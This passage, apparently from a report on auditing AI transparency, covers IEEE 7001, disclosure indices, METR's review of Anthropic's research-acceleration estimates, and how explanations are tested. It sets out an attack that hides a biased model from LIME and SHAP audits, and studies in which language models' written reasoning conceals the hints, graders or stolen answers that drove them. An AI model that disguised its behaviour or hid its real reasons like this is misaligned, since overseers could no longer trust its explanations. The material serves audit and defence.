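An earlier ethical risk assessment of the bear followed BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. As Robohub's *RoboTed* explains, the guide defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The assessment identified hazards such as a child becoming addicted to the bear or believing that it cares for them. It also found that the bear kept no event log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added one.

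For users, the bear meets levels 1 and 2. Parents get a manual that explains the risks, how to guard against hackers and how to check that personal data is gone. Parents and children get an interactive online guide. The bear does not meet level 3 because it has no "why" function.

The bear meets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or wakes it. This score is open to challenge because the proposed rule behind level 1 calls for a machine to identify itself at the start of any interaction, and a friend who joins the game ten minutes later hears no announcement. A strict assessor might ask how the bear treats newcomers before awarding the level.

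For safety certifiers, the bear meets level 2. It has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can get descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it.

The bear also meets level 2 for accident investigators because of the new log. If the bear crawled off a staircase, the log would show what its sensors registered and what its motors did, but it would not have to show the software's decisions or the reasons for them.

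For lawyers and expert witnesses, level 2 requires an ethical risk assessment that they can see, and the maker has one.

The result is a profile of levels: users 1 and 2, public 1, certifiers 2, investigators 2, and lawyers 2. It does not indicate whether any of these levels is high enough for a child's toy.

### Setting the levels in advance

That judgement requires a target, and the drafters provide a second procedure for setting one, the System Transparency Specification. Their example is nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company first visits these sites and talks to staff and cleaning contractors. It then writes down the level of transparency it needs for each group, drafts a product specification, and puts the draft through an ethical risk assessment. If the assessment finds problems, nextVac revises the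 specification and assesses it again.

It sets levels 1 and 2 for both users and the public. Certifiers get level 3, which adds a simulation of the robot to the documents. Investigators also get level 3, which for them means a log that includes high-level decisions. Lawyers get level 4, because the company already has certified quality management and keeps complete audit trails for its ethical governance.

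nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides that users don't need a "why" function because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It does without logged reasons because the robot has a limited repertoire and does not learn. An auditor can check both arguments later. If a software update gave the robot the ability to learn its routes, the second argument would collapse, and the requirement for investigators would need another look.

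This makes the specification more useful to an auditor than the scale alone, because an audit needs criteria fixed beforehand. An auditor can check a system against "level 3 for investigators" but not against "transparent". The value of the audit then depends on the quality of the risk assessment used to set the levels. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, describes a real assessment of this kind, which combined the BS 8611 method with a planning tool called the ethics canvas.

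### What "compliant with 7001" means

Under the draft's rule, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The supplier of the warehouse's 300 robots could therefore claim compliance by giving users a decent manual, even if the robots kept no logs and the supplier refused to show certifiers any documents. The groups are independent, so a system can score well for users and poorly for investigators.

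The drafters call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want makers to publish the whole profile instead, though they accept that the minimum might be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use. They set the threshold low so that the same standard could apply to a music recommender and a driverless car. As a result, a maker can truthfully claim compliance while telling buyers almost nothing. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask for all five scores and for the specification the maker was trying to meet.

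### A scheme with a pass mark

In IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, assessors award a certification mark. The programme's transparency criteria, which IEEE says are not an IEEE standard, consist of six "drivers" that promote transparency and three "inhibitors" that reduce it. The drivers include good governance, clear descriptions of how the system operates, and users' awareness that they are dealing with a machine. The inhibitors are deceptive or concealed behaviour, fear of liability, and protection of trade secrets. Assessors use the inhibitors to consider why a company might withhold information, whereas IEEE 7001's levels concern whether the information is there.

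Each driver has mandatory and recommended requirements and a list of evidence. For awareness, users must know whether a product contains an autonomous element and be able to opt out and challenge a decision. Suitable evidence would be a notice that appears before use, a way to reach a human operator, and a working procedure for challenges. The criteria also assign duties to developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators.

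The assessment starts with a risk profile that rates the system's impact as low, medium or high. A product that is likely to injure people must satisfy every requirement. Assessors report whether they found anything critical in the mandatory requirements, and score the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is normally a pass, though a risky element may need a higher score.

A pass mark is easier for a buyer to use than a five-part profile, but it leaves more to the assessor's discretion. The scale has no general rule for separating "needs improvement" (2) from "meets baseline requirements" (3), so two assessors could easily disagree about the same documents. One driver calls for "complete confidence in total system behavior", which no documentary evidence could establish for a system that learns. The specification sets out only the first of three tiers of criteria, so an outsider who reads it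 will not know everything the assessor examined.

### Use on real systems

Researchers have mostly used IEEE 7001 as design guidance or as a model for other instruments. Published level-by-level assessments of named robots, vehicles or language-model products are hard to find. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a standard promoted as testable.

*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) applied IEEE 7001 to a physical robot. The two-armed robot, Tiago++, played an assistant in a mock hardware store, where it advised customers on drills, opened an account for them and handed over a bottle of mould remover. One version of the experiment added explanatory signs based on the standard, and about 21 of the 146 participants saw that version. The study produced a data set on people's emotional reactions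 but did not score the robot's transparency.

The robot's transparency would have been awkward to score in any case, because a hidden operator was choosing its lines from a prepared set. An assessor would have had to ask whether customers had honest information about what caused its behaviour.

For language models, the nearest case is an assessment of ChatGPT by Winikoff and colleagues, who used their own scoresheet. They asked it to recommend activities for visitors to a city and then to explain its recommendations. They expected it to do badly, but it handled a wide range of questions quite well. On IEEE 7001's scale for users, such answers look like levels 3 and 4, which the drafters had considered beyond the robots of 2021. However, Winikoff and colleagues found no information on steps to make the explanations match the system's actual reasons. An assessor who takes the word "honest"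 in the definition seriously could not award either level based on fluent answers alone.

The drafters hoped IEEE 7001 would lead to more specific standards, such as ones for vehicles or healthcare. IEEE has meanwhile begun a more general standard that will have indicators for transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. Its working group approved a first draft in April 2026.

### Limits of the method

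Making a system more transparent does not always help people understand it. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions* (2023), women with children watched a video of a humanoid robot called Pepper screening a pregnant woman, played by an actress, for depression. In the more transparent version, the robot said more about its use of her data and displayed an explanation of how it had reached its conclusion. Viewers found that version clearer and more persuasive, but by the study's objective measures, their understanding of the decision process stayed low whichever version they saw, which is a bad result for anyone who wants calibrated trust. Although the design followed other guidelines, an assessor would probably have counted the displayed explanation toward level 3 for users.

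People may also fail to notice the information. In *Here's looking at you, robot* (2023), participants paid attention to the robot's gaze and speech, and its transparency cues did not correlate with their trust.

The drafters partly concede the point. They sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and without a purpose it was hard to say how to measure compliance. They also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. Their definition offers a remedy by requiring transparency to take a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder. An auditor could give a shift supervisor the manual and ask her to predict what the robot will do when a pallet blocks the aisle. If she can't, the robot is arguably not transparent to her, even though she has the manual.

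Even if a company discloses all of a neural network's weights, training data and source code, nobody may be able to say why the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Winfield, Booth and colleagues ask whether such a system counts as transparent but do not settle the question. Their working group also debated whether a raw log is enough or whether people need an interpretation of it, which can introduce errors of its own. The scale for investigators works reasonably well here, because a dump of internal numbers would hardly count as the "reasons" at level 4. The problem is harder for certifiers, because much of what they receive is material to inspect.

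The drafters think it still makes sense to grade learning systems, especially when the grades are poor, because a low score exposes a gap that the maker might otherwise leave unmentioned. That seems right, provided the maker publishes the score.

Openness can also conflict with security and privacy. Secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers, and an explanation from RoboTED might reveal something personal about the child who owns it. The drafters let an ethical risk assessment determine how much transparency is appropriate, and they tie transparency statements closely to established security standards. A company can often disclose how it protects data without disclosing the data. In their example of software that supports medical decisions, someone verifies that patient information is encrypted and goes only to a limited list of providers.

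This works less well for recorders. nextVac promises investigators a log of what the robot sensed, and promises hospitals that the log will contain no personal data. If the robot navigated by camera, its sensor data would include pictures of patients in their beds, and the company would have to blur them or weaken one of the promises.

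## Disclosure and how it is scored and checked

Disclosure is what an organisation publishes or tells people about its system and practices. IEEE 7001 grades how much different groups can learn about a single machine, whereas an audit of disclosure starts from the organisation's own statements. The auditor must check separately whether the organisation published the required information, whether that information is specific enough to use, and whether it is true.

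Suppose a contract requires the supplier of the warehouse robots to publish accident figures every quarter. A web page stating that the robots "rarely cause injuries" would count as publication, but it would be too vague for an insurer to use. "Four injuries in 90,000 hours of operation" is specific enough to help set a premium. An auditor would need the warehouse's accident book to find out whether the supplier left out a fifth injury. Public scoring exercises concentrate on whether figures are published and specific, because anyone can check that online. Checking whether the figures are true usually requires access to the company.

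### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most developed scoring exercise covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, image generators and software agents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators. Despite its name, the Index mostly measures disclosure, because companies earn points for what they publish, not for how well readers understand it. The December 2025 edition is the third, and the latest listed on the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

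The indicators fall into three domains, which follow a model from its raw materials to its use.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Mean points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Who uses the model and for what, monitoring, usage rules, accountability | 17.8 |

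The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to write a report addressing all 100 indicators within four weeks, or up to six on request. The team compiled reports itself for six others it considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for 8. Some passages it returned only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything by hand. Of the companies that declined to take part, one said its team was too busy. Some, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score.

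Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent and settled the other 138 by discussion. Since most answers were "no", two scorers would have agreed on more than half by chance, so the agreement rate is good but a little less impressive than it looks.

Every company received its provisional scores, even if it had not submitted a report, and had a week to give a first response. Many sent corrections or new information, and some met with the team. This stage raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The exchanges also led to the publication of new information, which is part of the purpose of the Index, although an unscored company might call them lobbying.

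### One indicator, from definition to score

Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The "capabilities taxonomy" indicator covers whether the developer discloses the specific capabilities or tasks for which it optimised the model during post-training. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer shapes a model that has already learned from a large amount of general data.

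Until 2024, a company could earn the equivalent point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think that this rewarded useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. The 2025 version requires the developer to list the capabilities it specifically optimised.

Suppose a developer writes, "Our model drafts, edits and summarises text." This would probably have earned the point in 2024. In 2025 both scorers enter 0, because a law firm looking for a model to review contracts can't tell from that sentence whether the developer trained the model for such work. After seeing the score and the reason for it, the developer replies that it optimised the model for contract review, arithmetic and translation between Spanish and English, and agrees to publish the list, so the score changes to 1.

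Nobody has checked the training records to see whether the developer optimised the model for contract review. Nobody has verified most of the indicators either, although outsiders can confirm a few directly, such as whether a company has released its model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour).

The notes also let a company earn some points without disclosing the information itself, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the figures are public. A company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can still earn the point for energy use by saying so and naming the cloud provider that has the figure. If a contract forbids a company to disclose something, the company generally earns the point by being clear about the contract. Both rules are fair to companies, and readers still learn whom to ask next.

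### What the scores show

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 14. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did. Its score suggests that companies can meet the indicators, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies did better throughout. Firms with a large consumer business may have more to lose from disclosing their training data, or may face less pressure from customers to do so.

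The companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points. Nine of the 13 companies named the provider of their computing power, which was the only upstream indicator that a large majority met. Stanford CRFM also lists six companies, including Google and OpenAI, that earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

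Most companies published test results for their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters to an auditor because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing the scores will raise the lowest scores more than the others.

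### Why the average fell

The mean fell from 58 in 2024, about a year and a half earlier, partly because the measurement changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 9 stayed the same. The team produced the rest by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and made several of them stricter.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the Index for the first time in 2025, with scores between 14 and 32. Without these four, the 2025 mean is about 49. Of the companies contacted, 30 percent agreed to write their own reports, down from 74 percent in 2024. This lowers scores because a company can include previously unpublished information in its report, whereas the team can find only what is already public. Company reports had raised scores in 2024, when the team first asked for them and the mean rose from 37 to 58.

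Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, although both companies wrote reports in both years. The new indicators presumably account for some of those losses, but Writer and IBM were scored on the same indicators and improved. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be cleaner, though nine is a small number from which to infer a trend.

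### What developers of agents publish

Software agents act through tools, which creates risks that a report on the underlying foundation model may not cover. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, published in February 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. The team filled in a long form on each agent's origins, design, capabilities and safety features, and recorded where they found no information. The index does not give an overall score.

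Developers usually described what their agents could do but published little about safety. The team found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. It found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents it judged to be especially autonomous.

A field may be empty even when tests have been run. The developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or may rely on tests of the underlying model that another company published. A bank choosing an agent can't distinguish these cases from one in which nobody tested anything, so it has good reason to ask the developer before buying.

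### Labels on AI-generated content

A label stating that AI produced an image discloses very little, and outsiders can easily check its accuracy. A tester generates an image, so its origin is certain, and then looks for the label. To find false alarms, the tester looks for the label on ordinary photographs. Meta reworded its "Made with AI" label in 2024 after photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures with minor edits.

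In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. They found that 38 percent used adequate machine-readable marks, which software can detect even when people can't see them. Visible labels on deepfakes were even less common.

A mark helps viewers only if the platform showing the image reads it and displays a notice. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* tested this by uploading a single video from OpenAI's Sora, with its embedded record of origin, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger test that year, the publication *Indicator* made roughly 500 posts containing AI-generated images and video, and platforms labelled about 30 percent of them.

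These tests took place before the EU required labelling. Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the duty to tell customers about chatbots, also requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The grace period for older systems is now over, so repeating the 2025 tests would give a first measure of compliance.

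### Other duties to disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of new foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary sets a minimum level of detail and asks larger companies to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains from which they collected data. An auditor can check such a list for completeness far more easily than a statement about "publicly available sources". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

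Much of the disclosure that Article 53 requires is not public. Providers must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and give information to companies that build on their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show compliance and includes a standard form for the documentation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the Index, mainly on downstream topics such as usage policies. Since the companies chose whether to sign, the Code may not have caused the difference.

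California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks, and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

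Besides requiring publication, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an independent audit to find them. It also lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. A prosecutor could therefore later compare the published version with the full one, which ordinary readers can't see.

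### Checking a published risk report against internal evidence

In 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the two versions of a risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One section of Anthropic's risk reports covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research, since very fast progress could leave people little time to notice and correct dangers. METR reviewed this section in two successive reports.

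METR (2026) found in May that the reasoning in the February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the number of respondents, the coarseness of the questions and the way the survey framed them. The conclusion might still have been correct, but the survey gave readers little reason to believe it.

The next report came out in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed signs that its models were accelerating research and raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The difficulty was in how the company described the size of the acceleration.

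*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

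The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was still below the threshold, while readers of the private one would have concluded that it might be over it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

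The published sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so an auditor who compared only the two numbers would have passed it. But the public wasn't told how uncertain the estimate was. To check whether a disclosure is true, an auditor has to compare what a reasonable reader would conclude from it with what the company believed at the time.

METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it unusual access between 12 August and 29 October. According to Brinsa, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once but its rate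 had otherwise not changed. That argument no longer fits the data when the internal models are included.

METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. Most of the team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. An index that combines many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis, and 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, which it called a subjective estimate.

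These qualifications are easily lost. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only the factor of two, without the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works for METR but took no part in the assessment, read only the public version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a securities filing from the same week, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

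METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

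The table shows readers where the gaps are, which is much better than leaving evidence out silently. Readers still can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion, and Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The outside review therefore corrected the public's impression of a report the public couldn't verify, but the public couldn't verify the review either. The correction is still valuable because METR had less reason than Anthropic to favour a low number, and Anthropic did not dispute the result.

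A committee of the UK's House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this was no reason to refuse to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

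## Explainability and how explanations are tested

Companies' published reports describe their systems in general, but someone refused a loan wants to know the reasons for that decision. IEEE 7001 gives credit for a function that answers "why did you just do that?", but an auditor also has to check whether the answers are true and whether people can understand them.

Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a score from 0 to 1, and the bank approves anything from 0.5 up. One applicant scores 0.35. The bank's letter to her gives low income and two missed payments as the main reasons. An auditor can test that letter for three qualities:

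- **Faithfulness:** did income and missed payments really produce the low score?
- **Stability:** would a nearly identical applicant get nearly the same reasons?
- **Comprehension:** can the applicant predict the model's decisions better after reading the letter?

An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. A printout of all the model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could use it. "We considered your overall financial position" is easy to read and completely stable, since every applicant gets the same sentence, but it doesn't explain why any applicant was approved or refused.

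### Where explanations come from

Some models are simple enough to read. If the bank used a points table, the table would be the explanation. Most current models are too complicated for that, so companies use separate software to explain a model's decisions after it makes them. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, change the model's input many times and record what happens to the output, without needing to look inside the model (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

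LIME starts from the refused application and generates a large number of imaginary variants, with slightly different incomes, ages and payment records. It gets the model's score for every variant. Then it looks for a simple formula that reproduces those scores, and counts variants close to the real applicant more heavily than distant ones. In symbols, it chooses the formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

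Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is a variant, f(x′) is the model's score for it, g(x′) is the simple formula's score, and π(x′) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which LIME measures by the number of features the formula uses. In the resulting formula, each extra €1,000 of income might add 0.05 to the score and each missed payment might subtract 0.12. These figures hold only for applicants similar to this one, and the same changes may affect a millionaire's score quite differently.

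SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players to divide the gap between the applicant's score and an average score among the model's features. To simulate removing a feature, SHAP replaces the applicant's value with values from a comparison group. If the group's average score is 0.60 and the applicant's score is 0.35, the gap is −0.25. SHAP might assign −0.20 to her income, −0.10 to missed payments and +0.05 to her long employment, which add up to −0.25. The shares depend on the comparison group. For example, her income may not be low compared with the incomes of other refused applicants. An auditor should therefore record which group the bank chose.

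LIME's formula is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one. LIME builds a new surrogate for each decision, but a company can also build a single surrogate for all of its model's decisions, such as a short decision tree that reproduces most of them.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the result, such as "With €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan." They are the easiest kind to check, because the auditor can enter the higher income and see whether the score passes the 0.5 approval threshold. But most decisions have many true counterfactuals, and the bank can choose which one to send. If a different postcode would also have got the applicant the loan, a letter that mentions only income is accurate but omits the effect of postcode, which a regulator would most want to know about. So the auditor should also test changes that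 the letter doesn't mention, starting with features the bank should not use.

### Are these the real reasons?

The usual check on a list of reasons is a deletion test. The auditor removes the features that the explanation cites and measures how far the score falls:

drop(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

where S is the set of removed features. Suppose an approved application scored 0.90, and the explanation cites three features. Without them the score falls to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. That means little until the auditor has something to compare it with, so she removes three features at random. The score falls to 0.82, a drop of 0.08. The cited features therefore mattered about seven times as much as the random ones. One random draw could be a fluke, so in practice she would repeat it many times and compare 0.55 with the whole spread.

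The same test works on systems that use cameras. If the maker of the delivery robot says it braked because of a shadow, the auditor can remove the shadow from the recorded image and run the software again on the edited version. If the robot still brakes, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

A large drop shows that the cited features had influence, but not that the list is complete. A fourth feature might have mattered just as much, and the auditor can find it only by removing features that the explanation left out. Overlapping features can also make an influential feature look unimportant. If the application form asks for both income and tax paid, removing income alone may hardly change the score, because the model can still infer it from the tax. Removing a feature can also create an unrealistic applicant. A loan model needs some value for age, and if the auditor fills in the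 average, she may create a 41-year-old who has held the same job for 38 years. The model's score for that applicant may not show how it scores real people.

Companies often report a surrogate's agreement, the share of cases in which the simple model gives the same answer as the complicated one. This figure can be badly misleading. Suppose the bank's model approves 950 of 1,000 applications. A surrogate that always answers "approve" agrees with the model 95 percent of the time, but it can't explain any of the refusals, and the refused applicants are the ones asking for explanations. The auditor should measure agreement separately for the 50 refusals, where this surrogate scores zero.

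All of these measures are indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold standard exists for faithfulness when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning, and recommends using several measures together. The paper covers language models, but the same problem applies to a loan model that nobody can interpret.

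### Stability and comprehension

To test stability, the auditor makes a change that should not matter, such as adding €10 to the applicant's income, and generates the explanation again. If the score stays at 0.35 but the top three reasons change from income, missed payments and employment to age, postcode and income, the lists share only income, which suggests that the explanation is unstable. Slack and colleagues cite research in which some methods produced very different explanations after tiny changes in the input, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. LIME also chooses its variants at random, so it is worth running it twice on the same application.

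Unstable explanations can come from the model rather than the explainer. If a model is erratic near its threshold, a faithful explanation will be erratic too. The auditor can identify the source by checking whether the model's own scores change sharply when the input changes slightly.

Whether explanations help people understand a model has to be tested on people. The auditor recruits applicants or loan officers, shows half of them a set of decisions with explanations and the other half the same decisions without, and asks everyone to predict the model's decisions on new cases. If the first group gets 75 percent right and the second 60 percent, the explanations improved accuracy by 15 percentage points. The new cases should include some where the model behaves oddly, since people can guess the obvious ones without help. The participants should resemble the real audience, because an explanation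 that helps a data scientist may not help a customer. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) warn in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that explanation techniques may satisfy a regulator and still be unintelligible or irrelevant to the people affected.

Asking participants whether they found an explanation helpful is easier than testing whether they can predict the system's behavior, but it is a poor substitute. A fluent explanation can satisfy people, and perhaps make them too willing to rely on the system, without improving their predictions.

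### Innocent explanations for a biased model

The discussion so far has assumed that the company is honest. Slack and colleagues asked what would happen if a company wanted to use a discriminatory model and knew that a regulator would examine it with LIME or SHAP.

When the explainer LIME adds random noise to a real person's record, the result usually doesn't look like a real record, and software can learn to tell the difference. Slack and colleagues used this difference to build a deceptive model in three parts. A detector decides whether an input looks real. If it does, a biased model makes the decision. If the input looks like one of the explainer's variants, a harmless model answers instead. The explainer therefore mostly tests the harmless model, even though the biased model makes the decisions about real people.

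They tested the attack on three sets of real data: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model decided purely by race in the first two and purely by gender in the third. The harmless model used one irrelevant feature. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack made the explanation rank the irrelevant feature first instead of race or gender.

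| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

In one defendant's LIME explanation, race had a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 after it, and the 0.42 shifted to the irrelevant feature. Under LIME, the disguised model made the same decisions as the biased one on every real test case. Under SHAP, it matched the biased model on 75 to 91 percent of cases. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two features, because it tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out. The attack then succeeded in about 70 percent of cases.

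These results suggest some defences. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor should run both, without announcing her settings in advance. The attack also failed when the detector could not tell variants from real records, so the variants should be realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the attack, and uses the results on the Florida defendants as its reference point. An auditor can also look for the disguise itself by comparing the model's behaviour on real records and on variants. Something is wrong if race predicts the decisions perfectly in one set and not at all in the other.

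The simplest defence is to compare the model's decisions with each defendant's race, which needs no explanation tool. With a few hundred real decisions, an auditor would see immediately that the model labelled all the African American defendants, and no others, high-risk. A comprehension test on real cases would also have revealed a problem, because people who believed the innocent explanation would have predicted the model's decisions little better than by guessing. However, a company could choose a harmless-looking feature that closely tracks race as its false explanation, and people might then predict the decisions quite well.

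### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access can read this reasoning, but it still needs testing because the text is also model output and may omit what determined the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the design and repeats it on other models. The steps are simple:

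1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases mention the hint in the written reasoning.

The faithfulness rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases from step 3. In Anthropic's experiments it was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so in most cases a reader of the reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. Anthropic also tested models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

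Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model size predicted very little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 points. The rate also varied a lot with the kind of hint.

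| Hint added to the question | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

An auditor who tested only the last kind would get much too good an impression. The order is also unfortunate because ordinary users are more likely to mention an expert's opinion than to offer stolen answers.

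Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A customer who sees only the answer gets a much worse explanation than an auditor who can read the reasoning, so an audit report should state which text the auditor examined.

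### Why the rates disagree

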